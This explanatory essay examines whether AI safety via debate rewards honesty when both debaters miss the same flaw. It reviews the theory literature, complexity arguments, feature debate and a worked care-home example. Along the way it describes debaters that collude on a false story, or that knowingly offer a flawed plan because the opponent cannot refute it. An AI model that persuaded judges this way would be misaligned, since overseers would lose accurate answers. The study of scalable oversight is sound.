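# Does honesty still win an AI debate when neither debater can see the flaw?

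## What is AI safety via debate, and why should honesty win?

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two systems argue before a judge, who is a person or a model standing in for one. The judge picks a winner, who gains exactly what the loser loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method while at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and theorists were still publishing new versions of it in 2026. Its appeal rests on what can be called the honest-wins argument, that both debaters do best by giving true answers because a lie gives the opponent something to expose.

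Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on tasks where people cannot judge the answers unaided. A person can demonstrate some tasks for a system to copy. Other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are ones a person cannot do but can recognise when done successfully. Irving and colleagues were worried about a third kind, where a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but it might be wrong or invent flaws, so its criticism would need to be criticised in turn, and so on. In a debate, this exchange continues until the remaining dispute is small enough for a person to settle. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. Jurors know less than either witness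 but may still see which one has the better argument.

The need has grown since. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, attribute much of the recent progress in AI to tasks with automatic checks, such as code that must pass tests. Their example of a task without such a check is a research project in quantitative social science. An AI agent working on it makes many judgment calls and has to meet unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. An expert who read only the finished paper would struggle to tell whether the agent had done that. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

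### The rules, and what an equilibrium is

The 2018 game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

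The judge follows a plain-language instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The arguing is mainly for training. Afterwards, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer, since the system should by then have learned to give answers that would survive a debate. Step 2 also lets both debaters argue for the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, unlike in a trial, where somebody has to argue each side.

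Step 5 makes the game zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write the payoffs as V for one debater and −V for the other, with V between −1 and 1. These add up to zero however well the two sides debate, so only their relative performance counts.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and that a true answer beats a false one eight times in ten. When one debater tells the truth and the other lies, the truthful one averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the other averages −0.6. If both tell the truth, or both lie, each wins half the time and averages zero.

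| | Second debater tells the truth | Second debater lies |
|---|---|---|
| First debater tells the truth | 0, 0 | +0.6, −0.6 |
| First debater lies | −0.6, +0.6 | 0, 0 |

If both debaters lie, either one could raise its payoff from 0 to 0.6 by switching to the truth, so this pair is not an equilibrium. If both tell the truth, switching to a lie would lower a debater's payoff by 0.6, so neither switches. Truth from both sides is the only equilibrium. But if the lie wins eight times in ten, the signs in the table swap, and the only equilibrium has both debaters lying. The two cases have the same rules and differ only in how often the lie wins, which the rules do not determine.

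In real training, a debater's strategy, or policy, is how it plays across every question it might face. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might one day argue that a debate-trained system is safe. It defines equilibrium as the state in which neither debater can raise its expected payoff by adopting a different policy.

### Why a lie should lose

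Irving and colleagues say the method's usefulness depends on one central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it holds, they hope that at every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details or counterarguments the other missed. They also hope that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there.

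"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. A judge who hears only that can't tell whether somewhere else would be better. The other debater, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is now winning. If the judge could rank any two destinations correctly, the debate could end here and still work, because Alice would have learned to open with the best destination. If she opened with any other, Bob could name a better one.

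Alice then points out a problem the judge has forgotten, which is that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. This is an objection, a statement that exposes a flaw in an answer and defeats the answer if the judge accepts it. Alice is now ahead, until Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which defeats the objection and puts Bali back in front.

Each time, the judge's verdict changes because a debater supplies a fact that the judge lacked but can easily weigh. The debater has a strong incentive to supply it, because it turns a loss into a win. The debate ends when one debater resigns, expecting that no further statement would change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure does not end the debate, since the judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement, without thinking of passports, and sure of Alaska after the third, without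 thinking of the expedited service.

A debater who changes their answer loses. If Alice suggests Alaska and then responds to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should lose, even though Hawaii might be a fine suggestion, because changing her answer concedes that Bali beat Alaska. People often benefit from changing their minds when they discuss holiday plans, but the rule keeps the debate short. The judge hears only one line of argument out of an enormous tree of possible ones. The justification is that strong debaters pick the line that matters most, so its outcome is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game, without being able to assess the moves. Irving and colleagues also give a theorem from complexity theory on how far debate between unlimited debaters could extend what a limited judge can decide.

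Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how the same narrowing might work in software. One debater submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first debater defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second disputes one step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the production system runs a different version, so the judge only has to check the version number.

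The 2018 evidence for the central claim was slight. In the one experiment with machines, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit of its choice. The true digit won 88.9% of the time. People who informally played a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs found it very hard to lie. Irving and colleagues noted that a reader could accept the result for cats and dogs and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions.

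### Why the debaters are opponents, and usually copies

Training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive, and Irving and colleagues admit that this makes them uneasy. They rejected the alternative of rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, because nobody can measure honesty, and if someone could, debate would be unnecessary. In practice the reward would go to pairs of debaters that look honest, and the two could collude on a consistent but false story. In the holiday case, Bob would agree with whatever Alice said and never mention the passport, because raising it could only reduce the reward for both. Under zero-sum reward, a debater that stays silent about a flaw gives up a win. The method has no other way to push debaters to disclose flaws, so it depends entirely on one debater gaining from the other's mistakes.

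For that to work, the two must be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. The usual solution is self-play, in which a model competes against a copy of itself. Both debaters run on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they match in ability from the start. The debates also get harder as the model learns, because every improvement makes its next opponent stronger. Programs have learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level this way. Buhl and colleagues also use self-play in their sketch, with a single agent playing both sides during training. However, because the debaters are copies, they may share the same errors.

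Irving and colleagues considered going further and letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the intermediate results of its computation. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. It would help much less against a debater that is simply mistaken, because that debater has no hidden knowledge of the flaw for its opponent to find.

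### Sincere answers and correct answers

A debater's sincere answer is the one it believes is correct, but that belief can be wrong. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where honesty means saying what one believes to be true and truthfulness means saying what is true. Their example is a football referee who trusts the linesmen and is rewarded for every call that an infallible video review later finds correct. The referee's best policy is to follow the linesmen every time, so rewarding truth gets the referee's honest best guess, which is sometimes wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide when an agent has enough information to work out the answer and enough capability to use it, but the two can differ when the agent lacks either.

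Measurements of real models show that accurate beliefs and honesty don't always go together. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured models to make a false statement, then asked them about the same fact neutrally to establish what each model believed. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest about them (−0.60). These models are now old and the figures may not hold for current ones, but accuracy and honesty would still be separate measures.

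Writing on debate often uses "honest" to mean both sincere and correct. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as outputting correct answers. Li and colleagues aim for a game in which being "honest and correct" is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. In some formal models, debaters cannot be sincerely wrong because they are given the truth. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show both debaters the true state of the world before the debate starts, and Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, gives them the answer. Kovařík and Carey list debaters with imperfect information as an extension of their model, which they consider particularly relevant where human preferences are involved.

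In an invented example, a care home asks an AI system how to reduce falls among its residents. The system proposes keeping residents in their rooms for most of the day, with meals on trays and a member of staff to help with every trip to the bathroom. The plan would cut falls. The judge is the home's manager, who is conscientious but busy and reads the plan focused on falls. The manager does not notice that residents would lose their company at lunch and their freedom to walk in the garden, but would reject the plan at once if anyone pointed this out.

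The plan contains a value error, which is a mistake about what matters to people, or how much, that they would reject if someone showed it to them. When the opposing debater sees the error, the debate goes as it did in the passport example. The opposing debater wins with one sentence about lunch and the garden, and a proposer that expects that sentence learns not to offer the plan.

Now suppose that neither debater sees the loss. The proposer believes the plan is the best available, so it isn't lying. The opponent looks for weaknesses and disputes the staffing figures. Neither raises the decisive objection, though it is short, true and easy for the manager to accept. The central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, doesn't apply here because there is no lie to refute.

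Proponents of debate have left this largely open. In 2018, OpenAI did not guarantee that debate would arrive at correct statements, and it listed value-laden questions among the things still to test. Buhl and colleagues restrict their sketch to research questions about AI and exclude value judgements. In the care home example, it remains unclear whether debate would still favour the right answer when both debaters sincerely miss what the residents stand to lose, or would at least give one of them a reason to look for what it has missed.

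## What does the argument assume the debaters can find?

The argument that honesty wins relies on the opponent to expose the flaw in a false answer. It fails in the care home example because a debater can't expose a flaw it hasn't found, even when it would be rewarded for doing so. Most theory of debate avoids this problem by assuming very capable debaters, most clearly in the theorem that Irving and colleagues offered in support of the method.

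### "There is" and "for all"

Complexity theory sorts questions by the resources a computer needs to answer them. Irving and colleagues apply it to debate by replacing the human judge with a fast program, H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements, then outputs yes or no. "Fast" means that the running time grows polynomially with the question's length, for example as its square or cube, instead of doubling with every extra symbol.

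Without debaters, H can answer only easy questions. If one AI system makes one statement, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a sudoku. If a second system replies to the first, H can settle still more questions, such as chess puzzles. "White to play and mate in two" means that there is a move for White such that, for all replies by Black, there is a second White move that gives checkmate. Anyone who knows the rules can recognize checkmate. The puzzle is hard because "there is" and "for all" alternate. In a debate, Alice defends the answer and makes the "there is" statements, while Bob attacks it and supplies the replies.

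| Statements | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | The judge answers alone |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | There is a statement x that makes the judge say yes |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | There is a statement x after which the judge says yes, whatever reply y Bob gives |
| 3 | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | There is a statement x such that, for every reply y, Alice has an answer z that makes the judge say yes |

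The theorem concerns debates in which the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question. With a suitably chosen fast judge, optimal play in these debates gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one example. The proof is short because a textbook result shows that every PSPACE question can be written as an alternating formula like those in the table. Alice has a winning statement at each of her turns if the formula is true, whatever Bob does, and Bob has a winning reply if it is false.

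But the judge hears only one reply from Bob at each turn, and treats it as representing every reply he could have made. Someone watching the chess puzzle played out also sees Black make only one move. If Black chooses the best defence and White still gives mate, the spectator has good evidence that the puzzle's claim is true. If Black overlooks a saving move, the spectator learns very little from White's mate.

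The theorem is about ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where y covers every possible reply. A debate between real systems tests ∃x∈A ∀y∈B H(q, x, y), where A is the set of statements Alice can actually produce and B is the set of replies Bob can. Restricting x to A makes the test harder to pass, so some true answers lose because Alice can't defend them, while restricting y to B makes it easier to pass, so some false answers win.

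Suppose there are 10,000 possible replies to the care home plan, and only three of them, all about company or the garden, would lead the manager to reject it. If Bob can find 99% of the replies but none of those three, the plan still passes.

Irving and colleagues openly assume that the AI models have arbitrary computing power, which means Bob can find any reply. They also call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. They are hopeful because, at least in theory, debate might be limited only by the models' capacity and people's ability to train them, not by people's ability to supervise. The theorem therefore moves the difficulty of finding flaws from the judge to the debaters.

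### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the task of counting the prime numbers in a very large range. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but could never check them all. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in two and gives a count for each part, Bob points to a wrong one, and they continue until one number remains for the judge to check.

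For example, Alice might claim that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

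The judge checks 15, sees that it is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob. Apart from that check, the judge only had to confirm that Alice's halves added up.

Bob's job was much harder because he had to know each time which half was wrong. If he had started by disputing 0–7, where Alice's count of four is correct, she could have answered truthfully from then on and won with a false total. If Bob guessed, he would make four correct choices in a row one time in sixteen. If the range covered all numbers up to 100 binary digits long, he would need 100 correct choices, and guessing would succeed about once in 10³⁰ debates. To do better than guessing, he would have to know how many primes each part contains, which is the kind of question the debate was supposed to answer. The best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite would need around 10¹⁵ steps to count the primes in a range of that size.

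Now suppose Alice sincerely believes that 15 is prime, and Bob, a copy of her, believes it too. Bob also counts seven primes. When he compares his figures with Alice's, they all match, so he has nothing to dispute. The judge would have spotted the mistake immediately if anyone had mentioned 15.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Later theorists have tried to drop the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues note that the 2018 protocol works for debaters with unbounded computing power, and trace the idea to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines. Buhl and colleagues require honesty to be the equilibrium for debaters with realistic computational limits, so that training can reach it. They envision a protocol designed to defeat obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose faulty step neither debater can find with reasonable effort.

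These protocols limit how much the debaters can compute but place few limits on what they can learn about people. Li and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question with yes or no. The judge and both debaters can consult it. A debater in the care home case could therefore ask whether residents would mind eating every meal alone, and get the right answer.

However, the debater would first have to think of asking. It couldn't ask everything, because there are 2ⁿ possible questions of n binary digits and a practical protocol can use only a small number of queries. Access to human judgment would correct a debater that had considered the residents' company and wrongly decided that it didn't matter, but wouldn't help one that had never considered it.

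### Caveats in the 2018 paper

Irving and colleagues return to the assumption several times outside the theorem. In one example, a debater that switches its answer from Alaska to Hawaii loses. They justify this rule by assuming that training has reached equilibrium and that both debaters are "using the best arguments available." The rule penalizes a debater that discovers a better answer halfway through, so it makes sense only if neither debater had anything left to discover.

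Irving and colleagues also point out in a footnote that a model's limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information. In a game of perfect information, such as chess, both players can see everything that matters to the outcome, whereas in poker some cards are hidden. Debate looks like chess in this respect, since each debater hears everything the other says. But a weak chess player can see all the pieces and still miss the winning move, which has the same effect as if the move were hidden.

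The requirement that the debaters be about equally strong doesn't help here, since both can be too weak for the question. For example, a game between two well-matched chess beginners is poor evidence about which opening is best.

When a question is too hard to answer, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance, but only if it can successfully argue that its ignorance is justified. Otherwise "nobody can know" would win every debate. In the holiday example, Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. They point out that if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, the judge would see that debate had become useless. But if Alice was too confident and Bob couldn't win by attacking her confidence, people might never know.

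This nearly describes a shared blind spot. A proposer that knew it had given little thought to the residents' daily lives could say so, and the manager might then look into it. If the proposer doesn't know this, it will present the plan with full confidence, and its opponent could challenge that confidence only by noticing what the plan leaves out.

Irving and colleagues are similarly cautious about debaters that play slightly below optimally. They hope such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but not deliberately mislead the judge, and they call this hope "far from a solid argument." Even if they are right, the care home plan would still be approved if the debaters missed the argument against it.

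The experiment with handwritten digits also gave the debaters the answer and a way to predict the judge. The experimenters assigned one debater the true digit, so it couldn't argue for a wrong digit by mistake. Each debater chose its pixels by playing out 10,000 continuations per move and scoring them with the judge itself, so it could in effect test its arguments on the judge before using them. Irving and colleagues describe this as the limiting case of debaters that make no errors of generalisation. The high win rate for the truth therefore can't show what happens when debaters don't know the answer or can't predict the judge.

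### A model with fully informed debaters

Kovařík and Carey build the same assumption into a more general model. Their debate game draws a "world", w, from a set of possible worlds and shows it to both debaters. The debaters choose their answers at the same time, then take turns arguing. The judge carries out one "experiment", a limited check on the world, and rewards the debaters based on the exchange and the result. The debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth in w. A debate is truth-promoting if this error is zero whenever both debaters play an equilibrium strategy.

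Because the debaters have full information about each argument, the arguing phase is a zero-sum game of perfect information. Every equilibrium of such a game gives a player the same expected payoff, so a debater can work out, before anyone speaks, how well each answer would do if both sides argued optimally. Assuming full information makes the mathematics manageable, but it also means that debaters are never surprised by an argument and never fail to think of one.

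Kovařík and Carey then study a simple case called feature debate. A world is a list of numbers, its features, and each argument reveals one of them. The judge can take in N arguments from each side and updates its estimate correctly after each one. If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal them all by itself, after which the judge knows the answer. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as the scale allows. For example, if a claim is true only when all N + 1 features hold, its defender runs out of turns before showing them all, while the opponent reveals irrelevant features.

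The care home plan fits this model if it is acceptable only when four things are all true: it reduces falls, the staff can carry it out, the residents keep their company, and they keep their freedom to walk outside. Only the first two are true. With four turns each, the guarantee applies, and Bob needs only one turn to show that the plan is unacceptable, by revealing the loss of company. But the guarantee depends on a debater being able to reveal every relevant feature, and neither debater can reveal the loss of company or of the garden if neither thinks of it.

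Unlike the care home's manager, the judge in feature debate also knows which features matter and how they combine, though not their values. If each of the four features is equally likely to be true or false, the judge starts with a probability of 1/16 that the plan is acceptable. Learning that the plan reduces falls and that the staff can carry it out raises this only to 1/4, because the judge knows that two relevant features remain hidden. A manager who has forgotten about company and the garden would become certain that the plan is acceptable, thinking the two good features were all that mattered. The model covers people who lack facts but know what they care about, whereas someone making a value error overlooks something they care about.

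To model imperfect information, Kovařík and Carey suggest giving the debaters partial observations, I₁(w) and I₂(w), instead of w. If the observations differ, one debater may see what the other misses. Copies of one model that read the same material would have nearly the same observations, so both would miss whatever those observations leave out. Kovařík and Carey also suggest modelling unequal debaters by giving one algorithm two different computing budgets. That would represent a strong debater beating a weak one, but not two debaters overlooking the same thing.

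*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (Kovařík, 2020) describes debate as a way to have one copy of an AI system look for flaws in another copy's answers. This helps because some flaws are too hard for people to find but easy to confirm once pointed out. Kovařík adds that other flaws may be hard to confirm, or "too hard for the AI to find."

### Can every terrible outcome be explained?

So far, the mathematics has guaranteed that a decisive objection exists. A false PSPACE claim has a refuting reply, and a false answer in feature debate conflicts with some of the features. It is less obvious that a mistake about human values must have an objection that people could understand. Armstrong (2019), in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, asks this about the extreme case of a "hellworld", a world that is very bad by our own values, though it may look attractive on the surface.

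Armstrong first argues that some hellworlds must be too complicated to describe to us, since people can take in only a limited number of descriptions and nothing guarantees that the remaining worlds are all good. But a summary requires less than a full description. Armstrong imagines that a powerful and trustworthy AI, which always speaks in ways that increase our understanding, could tell us that a world violates our values, roughly which value it violates, and how that value follows from whatever procedure establishes our values. Because human values come from humans, Armstrong finds it hard to see how anything could violate them in a way that could never be summarised to us. This claim is known as the "no indescribable hellworlds" hypothesis.

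The hypothesis is plausible but not certain. One commenter replied that some works of art are bad for reasons the commenter can't explain in formal language, and Armstrong answered that this was the worry. The summary might also appeal to a value that people would reach only after long reflection and that a judge today might not recognise. More importantly for debate, Armstrong assumes that the imagined AI already knows what is wrong with the world. Armstrong considers whether such an AI could tell us, but gives no reason to think that any particular AI would know. Armstrong was also very sceptical that anyone could build a trustworthy AI of this kind, and thought doing so would probably amount to solving the whole problem of making AI friendly.

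Demski (2020), in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, turns the hypothesis into an argument for debate. If every terrible proposal has an explanation of why it is terrible, people could choose safely between proposals if something reliably gave them these explanations. An AI trained only to argue against proposals wouldn't be reliable, because it would also learn to produce clever objections to good proposals. Demski therefore assumes that bad objections have objections too, as do bad objections to those, and so on at every level. If a debate continues long enough, a debater that uses a bad argument should expect its opponent to defeat it.

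In Demski's example, a person asks how to spend a $100 bill. One system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The second concedes. A debater scores +1 for an objection that seems decisive, its opponent scores -2, and conceding scores 0. The scoring is not zero-sum, and Demski later admitted that the post gives little reason to prefer it.

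Debate serves a different purpose in Demski's argument than in the PSPACE theorem. Irving and colleagues model a judge with limited computing power who never makes a mistake, whereas Demski's judge can be fooled. In one example, a person asks an AI for short delivery routes and approves any route that comes with words such as "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking the distance. The extra rounds are meant to correct mistakes like this. Demski assumes that people can correct them when somebody explains them well enough.

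When both debaters are honest in Demski's game, they concede as soon as the rules allow, since neither has any reason to object. They would do the same if they shared a blind spot. The second debater would see nothing wrong with the care home plan and concede, and the transcript would look just like that of a successful debate.

### Weaker assumptions about people, stronger ones about AI

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah stated the assumption about debaters explicitly in the comments on Demski's post. He started with factored cognition, the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. In the strong version, a person can find the right subquestions unaided. In the weak version, a suitable tree of subquestions exists, and a person can check each step when someone else presents it. Debate needs only the weak version, but it also needs debaters that are "sufficiently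 powerful to find the full decomposition tree." In Shah's summary, debate assumes less about human abilities but more about the AI's.

Prime counting fits this description well. The tree consists of the ranges and their halves, and a person can check any step with simple addition. The debaters have to supply all the counts.

Shah then restated Demski's argument in the same way, with two premises: every dishonest argument has an objection that defeats it, and the debaters "are capable of finding a defeater if it exists." If both are true and nobody objects to an answer, the judge can conclude that no good objection exists. Shah applied this to the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before meeting Socrates, which nobody can answer. The honest answer is that the available information doesn't settle it. An opponent who disagrees can try to give a better answer, and if the debaters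 are playing optimally, its failure shows that no better answer was available.

An opponent's silence is stronger evidence that a plan is sound when the opponent is better at finding flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all plans have a serious flaw, that the opponent finds the flaw in a flawed plan with probability d, and that the judge never accepts an objection to a sound plan. If the opponent stays silent, the probability that the plan is flawed is (1 − d)/(2 − d).

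| Chance that the opponent finds a flaw (d) | Chance that a plan is flawed if the opponent is silent |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 0% | 50% |

If the opponent never finds a certain type of flaw, the opponent's silence gives the judge no evidence about whether that flaw is present. A high average d can hide this, because the opponent may find nearly every factual mistake but hardly any value errors of one kind.

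The discussion also raised the question of what counts as an honest answer, and Shah offered two definitions of what debate should provide. The first is the answer people would want the AI systems to give "if we knew everything that the AI systems know," and the second is what people would justifiably believe after a long time to reflect. Shah noted that the definitions differ when an AI knows something that it can't justify to people. The care home plan shows that they can also differ when people would recognize on reflection something that the AI systems missed. If neither system has noticed the residents' loss, knowing everything they know wouldn't reveal it. The plan could then pass as honest by the first definition, but it fails by the second because the manager would reject it on reflection.

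Demski and Shah also discussed what happens if every argument, good or bad, has some reply that would convince the judge. Shah argued that no scoring rule could then make honesty the only equilibrium, since nothing in the game would separate honest arguments from dishonest ones. Demski thought it safest to assume that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could always find a convincing reply, and hoped that honest replies would be easier to find. The case for debate then depends on what the systems learn to find during training, and Demski ended the discussion somewhat less confident in debate.

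### Four conditions

An objection can defeat a false answer only if four conditions hold: the objection exists, a debater finds it, the debater can express it within the debate, and the judge accepts it. Writers on debate often treat some of these conditions as one, but each can fail when the others hold.

A debater that knows exactly what is wrong with an argument may still be unable to express it. A commenter on Demski's post gave the example "You can't explain where the universe comes from without god." The commenter thought this argument was mistaken, but that a proper reply needed technical ideas about simplicity that are hard to convey quickly. Kovařík and Carey's result for N + 1 features is a mathematical version of the same problem. The judge may also fail to accept a flaw that the debater can express. Another commenter pointed out that someone might be able to describe a flaw in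 simple terms without the judge seeing that the description fits the argument.

| | An objection exists | A debater finds it | The debater can express it | The judge accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, theorem | Follows for any false PSPACE claim | Assumed, through unlimited computing power | Follows, with polynomially many statements | Assumed, through a judge that makes no errors |
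| Kovařík and Carey, feature debate | Built into the model | Assumed, since the debaters see the world | Proved for up to N features, can fail for N + 1 | Assumed, through a judge that updates correctly |
| Armstrong | Argued for | Assumed, through an AI that already knows | Argued for, at least as a summary | Assumed, through an AI that always improves our understanding |
| Demski | Assumed, for bad objections too | Left to training, and listed by Shah as an assumption | Assumed as part of the hypothesis | Assumed, if the explanation is good enough |
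| Kovařík | Taken for granted | May fail | May fail | May fail |

In the care home case, there is a one-sentence objection that would persuade the manager at once, but the plan gets through because neither debater finds it.

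## What does the game reward when a flaw goes unseen?

A debater that hasn't found the objection might still have a reason to avoid the care home plan. It might have learned that similar plans tend to lose, or expect its opponent to spot a problem. A small invented model helps show when such a reason exists.

Alice and Bob each offer one of two plans. Plan F, the flawed one, keeps residents in their rooms. Plan G adds handrails, better lighting and a staff member in the garden. It prevents fewer falls than F, but residents can still go for walks and spend time together. The judge is the home's manager, who is thinking about falls. If nobody raises the objection to F, the manager prefers F to G 70% of the time. If the debater who offers G raises the objection, G wins 90% of the time. If both debaters offer the same plan, each wins half the time.

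The model omits the arguments and specifies only the result, as Kovařík and Carey do for fully informed debaters. The table below gives Alice's chance of winning, which here also depends on who sees the flaw. Bob's chance is the remainder.

| Alice offers | Bob offers | Both see the flaw | Neither sees it | Only Alice sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | G | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| G | F | 90% | 30% | 90% |
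| F | G | 10% | 70% | 70% |
| F | F | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### When both debaters see the flaw, or neither does

If both debaters see the flaw, G is the dominant choice. If Bob offers G, Alice wins 50% of the time with G and 10% with F. If he offers F, she wins 90% with G and 50% with F. Bob faces the same odds, so both offer G. Neither has to mention the residents' company, because the threat of that objection is enough to deter them from offering F.

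If neither debater sees the flaw, offering F is the dominant strategy. If Bob offers G, Alice wins 70% of the time with F and 50% with G. If Bob offers F, she wins 50% of the time with F and 30% with G. Both therefore offer F, and the manager adopts it. The residents lose a great deal from this error, but each debater still wins half the time, the same as if both had offered G.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) defines a competing debater's reward as the probability that the judge's answer matches the debater's own, and describes this as an incentive to convince the judge regardless of correctness. The truth affects this reward only through what the judge hears. Rewarding agreement instead of victory wouldn't help, since two debaters that both offered F would agree perfectly.

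The rules also penalize a debater for acting on a vague suspicion. Suppose Bob feels uneasy about F but can't say why. If he switches to G while Alice stays with F, his chance of winning drops from 50% to 30%. His unease would help him only if it led him to an objection he could state, or if Alice might have an objection.

Win rates can't reveal the problem, because each debater wins half the time whether both offer G or both offer F. Kovařík and Carey propose reversing the speaking order as a check. If this changes the payoffs a lot, they say, the debate is probably far from promoting the truth. In their model, the advantage of speaking last equals the distance between the two answers. That distance is zero when both debaters offer F, so they would pass the check.

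Further play may not expose the flaw either. In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021), some players never learn that an action exists because rational play never reveals it.

### When only one debater sees it

Having one debater who can see the flaw doesn't guarantee that honesty wins. If only Alice sees it, she can offer G and expose F whenever Bob offers it. But she can also offer F herself, knowing that Bob can't expose it.

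Suppose the debaters choose their plans simultaneously, and both know the payoffs and that only Alice can raise the objection. Alice does better with F if Bob offers G (70% against 50%) and with G if he offers F (90% against 50%). Bob does better with F if Alice offers F (50% against 30%) and with G if she offers G (50% against 10%). Alice always wants to differ from Bob and he always wants to match her, so no fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium.

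Alice and Bob therefore both have to be unpredictable, as in rock, paper, scissors. Let q be the probability that Bob offers G. Alice wins with probability 0.5q + 0.9(1 − q) if she offers G, and 0.7q + 0.5(1 − q) if she offers F. The two probabilities are equal when q = 2/3. If Bob offered G more often than that, Alice would always offer F, and if he offered it less often, she would always offer G. The same calculation for Bob shows that Alice must offer G with probability 1/3. She then wins about 63% of the time.

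| Alice offers | Bob offers | How often this happens | Chance that F prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | G | 2/9 | 0% |
| G | F | 1/9 | 10% |
| F | G | 4/9 | 70% |
| F | F | 2/9 | 100% |

F wins about 54% of the time. Alice offers F in two debates out of three, even though she knows what is wrong with it. The original central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, is false here because Bob can't refute this lie at all. In experiments reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), real models also tended to choose the position that suited the judge's persona over the one that matched their own prior beliefs.

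A judge who accepts the objection more often makes the outcome slightly worse. If the objection always succeeded, instead of 90% of the time, F would win 56% of debates. If it succeeded only 70% of the time, F would win 50%. A stronger objection makes offering F riskier for Bob, so he offers G more often, and Alice's best reply to G is F.

The order of the answers also matters. If Bob answers first, he offers G, because Alice would beat F 90% of the time. She then offers F and wins 70% of the time. If Alice answers first, Bob copies her, so she wins half the time with either plan and has no reason within the game to prefer the good one.

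### Knowing the odds without knowing the flaw

In this example, Bob can't say what is wrong with F, yet he knows that Alice can defeat it. A debater could reach this position by losing repeatedly with similar plans, if it learned which plans were risky without learning to recognise the flaw in a new one. A debater that didn't suspect there was an objection would behave differently.

Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, define equilibrium for games in which players may not know about some of the available moves. In their opening example, player A can stop the game, which gives each player 1, or pass the turn to player B. B can then go across, which gives A 0 and B 2, or go down, which A would prefer to stopping. If A knew that B would go down, A would pass. But if A doesn't know that B can go down, A expects to get 0 from passing and so stops.

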